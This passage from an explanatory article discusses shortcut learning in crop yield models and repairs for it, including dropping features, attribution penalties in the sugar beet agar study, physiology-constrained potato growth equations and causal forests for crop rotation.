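| Separate dry winters from warm ones | Dry winters matter most | Warm winters matter most |
| Compare irrigated and dryland fields | Little or no loss with irrigation | Similar loss in both |
| Look at dry winters followed by wet springs | The loss shrinks | Little change |
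| Compare fields by previous crop | The benefit of snow is larger after crops whose stubble traps it | The loss is larger where the same pests had a host the year before |
| Add soil water at planting to the model | Winter weather loses importance | Winter weather stays important |
| Add insect and disease counts to the model | Little change | Winter weather loses importance |

Some of the data for these tests already exist. North Dakota State University's 2022 sunflower survey form (NDSU, 2023) has columns for location, yield, previous crop and whether the field was irrigated. In *Climate drives variation in optimal phenology*, Clark, Moore and colleagues (2025) used variety trials conducted across the Great Plains since 1978 to estimate the best flowering time in 341 environments. An analyst could match each trial with weather data from the preceding winter. The varieties in a trial share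 the same winter, so the effective sample size is closer to 341 than to the number of plots.

The size of the effect is also a test. The average US yield in 2021 was 1,554 pounds per acre, or about 1.74 t/ha. Suppose a dry winter leaves 25 mm less water in the soil and each missing millimetre reduces yield by 6 kg/ha. The loss is then 150 kg/ha, or about 9%. If the model lowers its forecast by 500 kg/ha after such a winter, soil water explains less than a third of the drop. The *Colorado sunflower water use, physiology and productivity dataset*, which has nine years of field data under different watering regimes, could provide a measured value to replace the assumed 6 kg/ha.

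Soil water is currently the explanation with the best independent support. *Evaluating crop rotations around the world using satellite imagery* (Kluger, Di Tommaso and Lobell, 2025) cites experiments in which standing wheat stubble trapped snow well and soybean stubble did not, so the soil held less water the following spring after soybean. If the same process explains the sunflower result, the benchmark was incomplete because it ignored everything before planting, and the model's result reflects an effect agronomists already knew about.

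A field trial could settle the question. Researchers could keep snow off some plots and water half of those before planting to restore soil moisture. If the watered plots yield normally and the unwatered ones do not, the missing water caused the loss. The trial would have to run for several years and would not test the effect of warmth.

### What it costs to drop a feature

If the checks show that a feature's link to yield is an accident of the data, the simplest repair is to remove the feature. In the earlier example of dark northern and pale southern soil, a model without soil brightness can only predict the overall mean of 6.5 t/ha. Its typical error rises from 0.5 to 1.6 t/ha in the two familiar regions. In the new region, where the soil is pale but yields average 8 t/ha, the error falls from 3.0 to 1.6 t/ha. Whether the repair is worth making depends on where people will use the model.

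Dropping a feature can also fail, because a network may infer the region from other satellite bands. Dropping it may also remove useful information along with the shortcut. Elevation can identify a farm, but it also affects temperature and drainage. A team that removes elevation loses information about both, unless it adds direct measurements of them.

### A network that looked at the agar

Researchers can also keep the input and penalise the model for relying on irrelevant parts of it. In an early example from plant science, *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease. The images showed small discs cut from leaves and placed on agar, a nutrient jelly. They were hyperspectral, recording many narrow bands of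 light, including some beyond the visible range.

The network reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, averaged over its accuracies for healthy and infected leaves, where guessing gives 50%. The team found this suspiciously good and examined attribution maps, which showed that the network relied on the leaf in healthy samples but on the agar in infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar reflected light differently in the two groups, so it was a useful clue in the laboratory, but it would be absent in a field.

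A plant scientist decided that using the background was always wrong, and the team marked the background in every image. They then retrained the network with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + λ × sum of (slope for each irrelevant part)²

The slopes are the kind used in integrated gradients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues' original version of this method uses slopes for the pixels, while Schramowski and colleagues used slopes for a late layer of the network that still preserves the layout of the image.

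A penalty of this form usually reduces a model's reliance on an input without removing it. Suppose a linear yield model raises its forecast by 0.8 t/ha for each standard deviation of elevation, and ignoring elevation would add 0.2 to its mean squared error. With λ = 0.5, training reduces the slope to about 0.3 t/ha. A larger λ would reduce it further but worsen predictions on farms like those in the training data.

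The team had no test images without the misleading clue, so they replaced the background with a uniform average. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Background of the test images | Original network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

On unchanged images, the correction lowered accuracy by four percentage points, but some of the original 99% came from the agar. The gain on altered images was 6 or 32 points depending on the replacement background, so its size is uncertain. A uniform background is also unlike anything in the training data, so it may have caused the original network to make errors for reasons unrelated to disease. Still, the corrected network did better on both sets of altered images, and its attribution maps now often highlighted the leaf spots.

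The repair worked less well on ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting the team tried made the network ignore the background completely. They think this is because the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used light outside the visible range, which colour photographs do not record. A yield model may likewise keep using a shortcut if its legitimate inputs contain too little information.

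The penalty needs a model with usable gradients, but Schramowski and colleagues also describe a method that works for random forests. They add copies of the training examples that keep the correct answers but have the irrelevant part randomised. In a test on pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner, accuracy on images with random patches rose from 48% to 82% with one copy per image and to 85% with three. For yields, an analyst could copy each field's row, keep the yield and randomise the elevation, so that elevation doesn't help prediction in the copies.

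Later researchers extended this work. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares methods that correct models through feedback on their explanations. *Right on Time* (2024) applies the idea to time series by having a person mark the time steps or frequencies that a model should ignore. In a satellite series, someone could mark the months before sowing, or a regular rhythm caused by the satellite's orbit rather than the crop.

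### Building physiology into the model

A third repair limits from the start what a model can learn. Developers can do this by feeding it the output of a process-based crop model, by designing its structure around crop growth, or by penalising impossible predictions. Verburg, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *Physiology-Informed Sparse Identification of Dynamic Crop Models*, published in October, chose the structure. They represented the daily growth of potato tubers as a short sum:

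growth rate = ξ₁θ₁ + ξ₂θ₂ + … + ξₖθₖ

Each θ is a term such as temperature, soil moisture, or temperature multiplied by soil moisture, and each ξ is a number fitted to the data. Crop physiology guided which variables the terms could contain: temperature, the air's demand for water, soil moisture, accumulated warmth and, in some versions, leaf area. The procedure starts with all the terms, removes the weakest, refits the rest and repeats. All varieties share the same terms, but each has its own values of ξ.

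The team tested the method on WOFOST simulations of five potato varieties at one location from 1984 to 1995, holding out one year at a time. The table shows the typical error in tuber dry weight during the season, in kg/ha, for models with products of up to three variables. The simulated weight reached about 20,000 kg/ha near harvest.

| Model | Weather and soil moisture only | With measured leaf area | With predicted leaf area |
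|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse equation | 499 | 528 | 523 |
| Same equation with all terms kept | 441 | 517 | 547 |
| Neural network | 469 | 521 | 545 |

Keeping fewer terms raised the error by 13% in the first version and 2% in the second, and lowered it by 4% in the third. An average growth curve for each variety had an error of 2,223 kg/ha, so most of the gain came from modelling the response to daily weather, whatever the type of model. For final yield, the sparse equations had an R² of 0.91 to 0.96. But differences between years made up 96% of the yield variation, so these values are weak evidence of how well the equations predict differences between varieties. With the year averages removed, R² was between 0.42 and 0.79 for the sparse equations and between 0.27 and 0.51 for the neural networks.

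The shorter equation is easier to read, but its individual terms were not reliable. In the version without leaf area, the sets of terms selected with different years held out typically overlapped by only 56%, because many terms were correlated. The resulting growth rates were much more alike. Verburg and colleagues therefore advise interpreting how the whole equation responds to a variable rather than single terms.

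One of those responses matched known differences between varieties. In the fitted equations, the contribution of accumulated warmth declined earlier for Premiere and Innovator than for the other three varieties. In WOFOST, these two need the least warmth between emergence and the start of tuber growth, 164 and 187 degree days compared with 222 to 280 for the others. The team did not give the equations these values, so the match is better evidence than the presence of temperature or soil moisture in the equations, which the choice of variables had almost guaranteed.

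The restrictions do not force the equation to behave like a potato crop. Some simulations produced negative values or tubers that lost weight, and the team warn that this could happen in conditions outside the training data. They have not yet tested the method on real fields, where measurements are noisy and much less frequent.

### Estimating one effect directly

Someone who wants to know what a farming practice does to yield can estimate that effect instead of reading it from a yield model's attributions. Kluger and colleagues did this for crop rotation in Canada, north-eastern China, France and the United States. They compared, for example, maize grown after soybean with maize grown after maize. Their method, a causal forest, is a random forest designed to estimate a difference between two groups:

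effect at x = average outcome of rotated fields like x − average outcome of unrotated fields like x

Fields are alike if they have similar weather, locations and years and, in the United States, the same irrigation status. For each field, the team also estimated the probability p that a similar field was rotated, and weighted the field by p(1 − p). A field where p is 50% gets a weight of 0.25, while one where p is 95% gets about 0.05 because few comparable fields were unrotated.

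The median benefit of rotation across 36 combinations of crops and countries was 4.5% of yield, whereas a review of field research had put it at 16%. The two figures measure different things, partly because experiments usually give rotated and unrotated fields the same fertiliser, while farmers who rotate tend to use less fertiliser and pesticide. Errors in the crop maps also mix up rotated and unrotated fields, which shrinks the estimate. The team used peak greenness as the outcome and converted it to yield afterwards, so they did not measure the harvest directly.

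The method assumes that the team measured everything that affects both rotation and yield. This assumption probably failed for maize and soybean grown after pasture in Canada, which appeared to yield less than the same crops grown without rotation. In about 64% of these samples, the land had changed from pasture to another use only once in ten years, so many farmers may have been converting poorer land to crops rather than rotating. Soil quality could cause a similar error elsewhere, but adding soil data in the United States barely changed the results. The published confidence intervals are narrow and do not account for errors of this kind.

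For a causal analysis, the analyst has to choose one effect and specify in advance what to hold equal, so it cannot replace attributions for screening dozens of features. It suits the sunflower question well. Farmers don't choose how dry the winter is, so comparing dry and wet winters in the same county avoids the pasture problem. Dry winters may still tend to come before dry summers, so the analyst would need to adjust for summer rain. Adjusting for soil water at planting would be a mistake when estimating the total effect, because it would remove the route by which a dry winter might lower yield.

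### Whether repairs hide discoveries

One objection to all these repairs is that forcing a model to agree with established crop science can hide discoveries. If Majumder and Mason had allowed only weather from the growing season, their models would have looked more plausible and nobody would have asked about winter weather. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on correct feedback and that scientists do not always know the right reasons for a prediction.

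A repair can also change the explanation more than the model. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) compared several ways of correcting image models. Judged by accuracy, all of them overcame the misleading clue, but they mainly improved explanations from the explanation method used in training. More worryingly, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that penalties on attributions clearly made explanations more plausible but gave weaker and less consistent protection when the shortcut stopped working.

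Explanations affect how much people trust a model. In a survey of 106 people by Schramowski and colleagues, participants trusted a simulated classifier less when its explanations pointed to the wrong rule, even though its answers had become correct. A repair that improved only the explanation could restore that trust without making the model safer to use.

A repair can change the model itself as well as its explanations, provided that researchers judge the repair by the model's predictions. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) added spurious features to training data and tested on clean data. Models also trained on the reasons for the correct answers performed best on every dataset. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found that training on images with only the relevant part visible changed behaviour more than penalising attributions did, as long as the shortcut and the real evidence were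 separable. The two are often inseparable in yield data. A modeller can blank out the land around a field, but cannot separate a soil map's information about fertility from its information about location.

The evidence for this reply comes mostly from shortcuts that researchers had planted or already identified. For a yield model, the equivalent test is to apply the repair, then measure the error in regions or years where the suspected shortcut no longer holds. Any new attributions should come from a different method than the one used for the repair.

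The risk of losing a discovery depends on which input the modeller removes. A farm number or a column of invented pesticide figures cannot reveal new crop science, so the modeller loses little by dropping either. Winter weather can affect a summer crop through the soil, so a sunflower modeller should keep winter weather in the model until they have done the within-county comparison, even if the explanation looks wrong.
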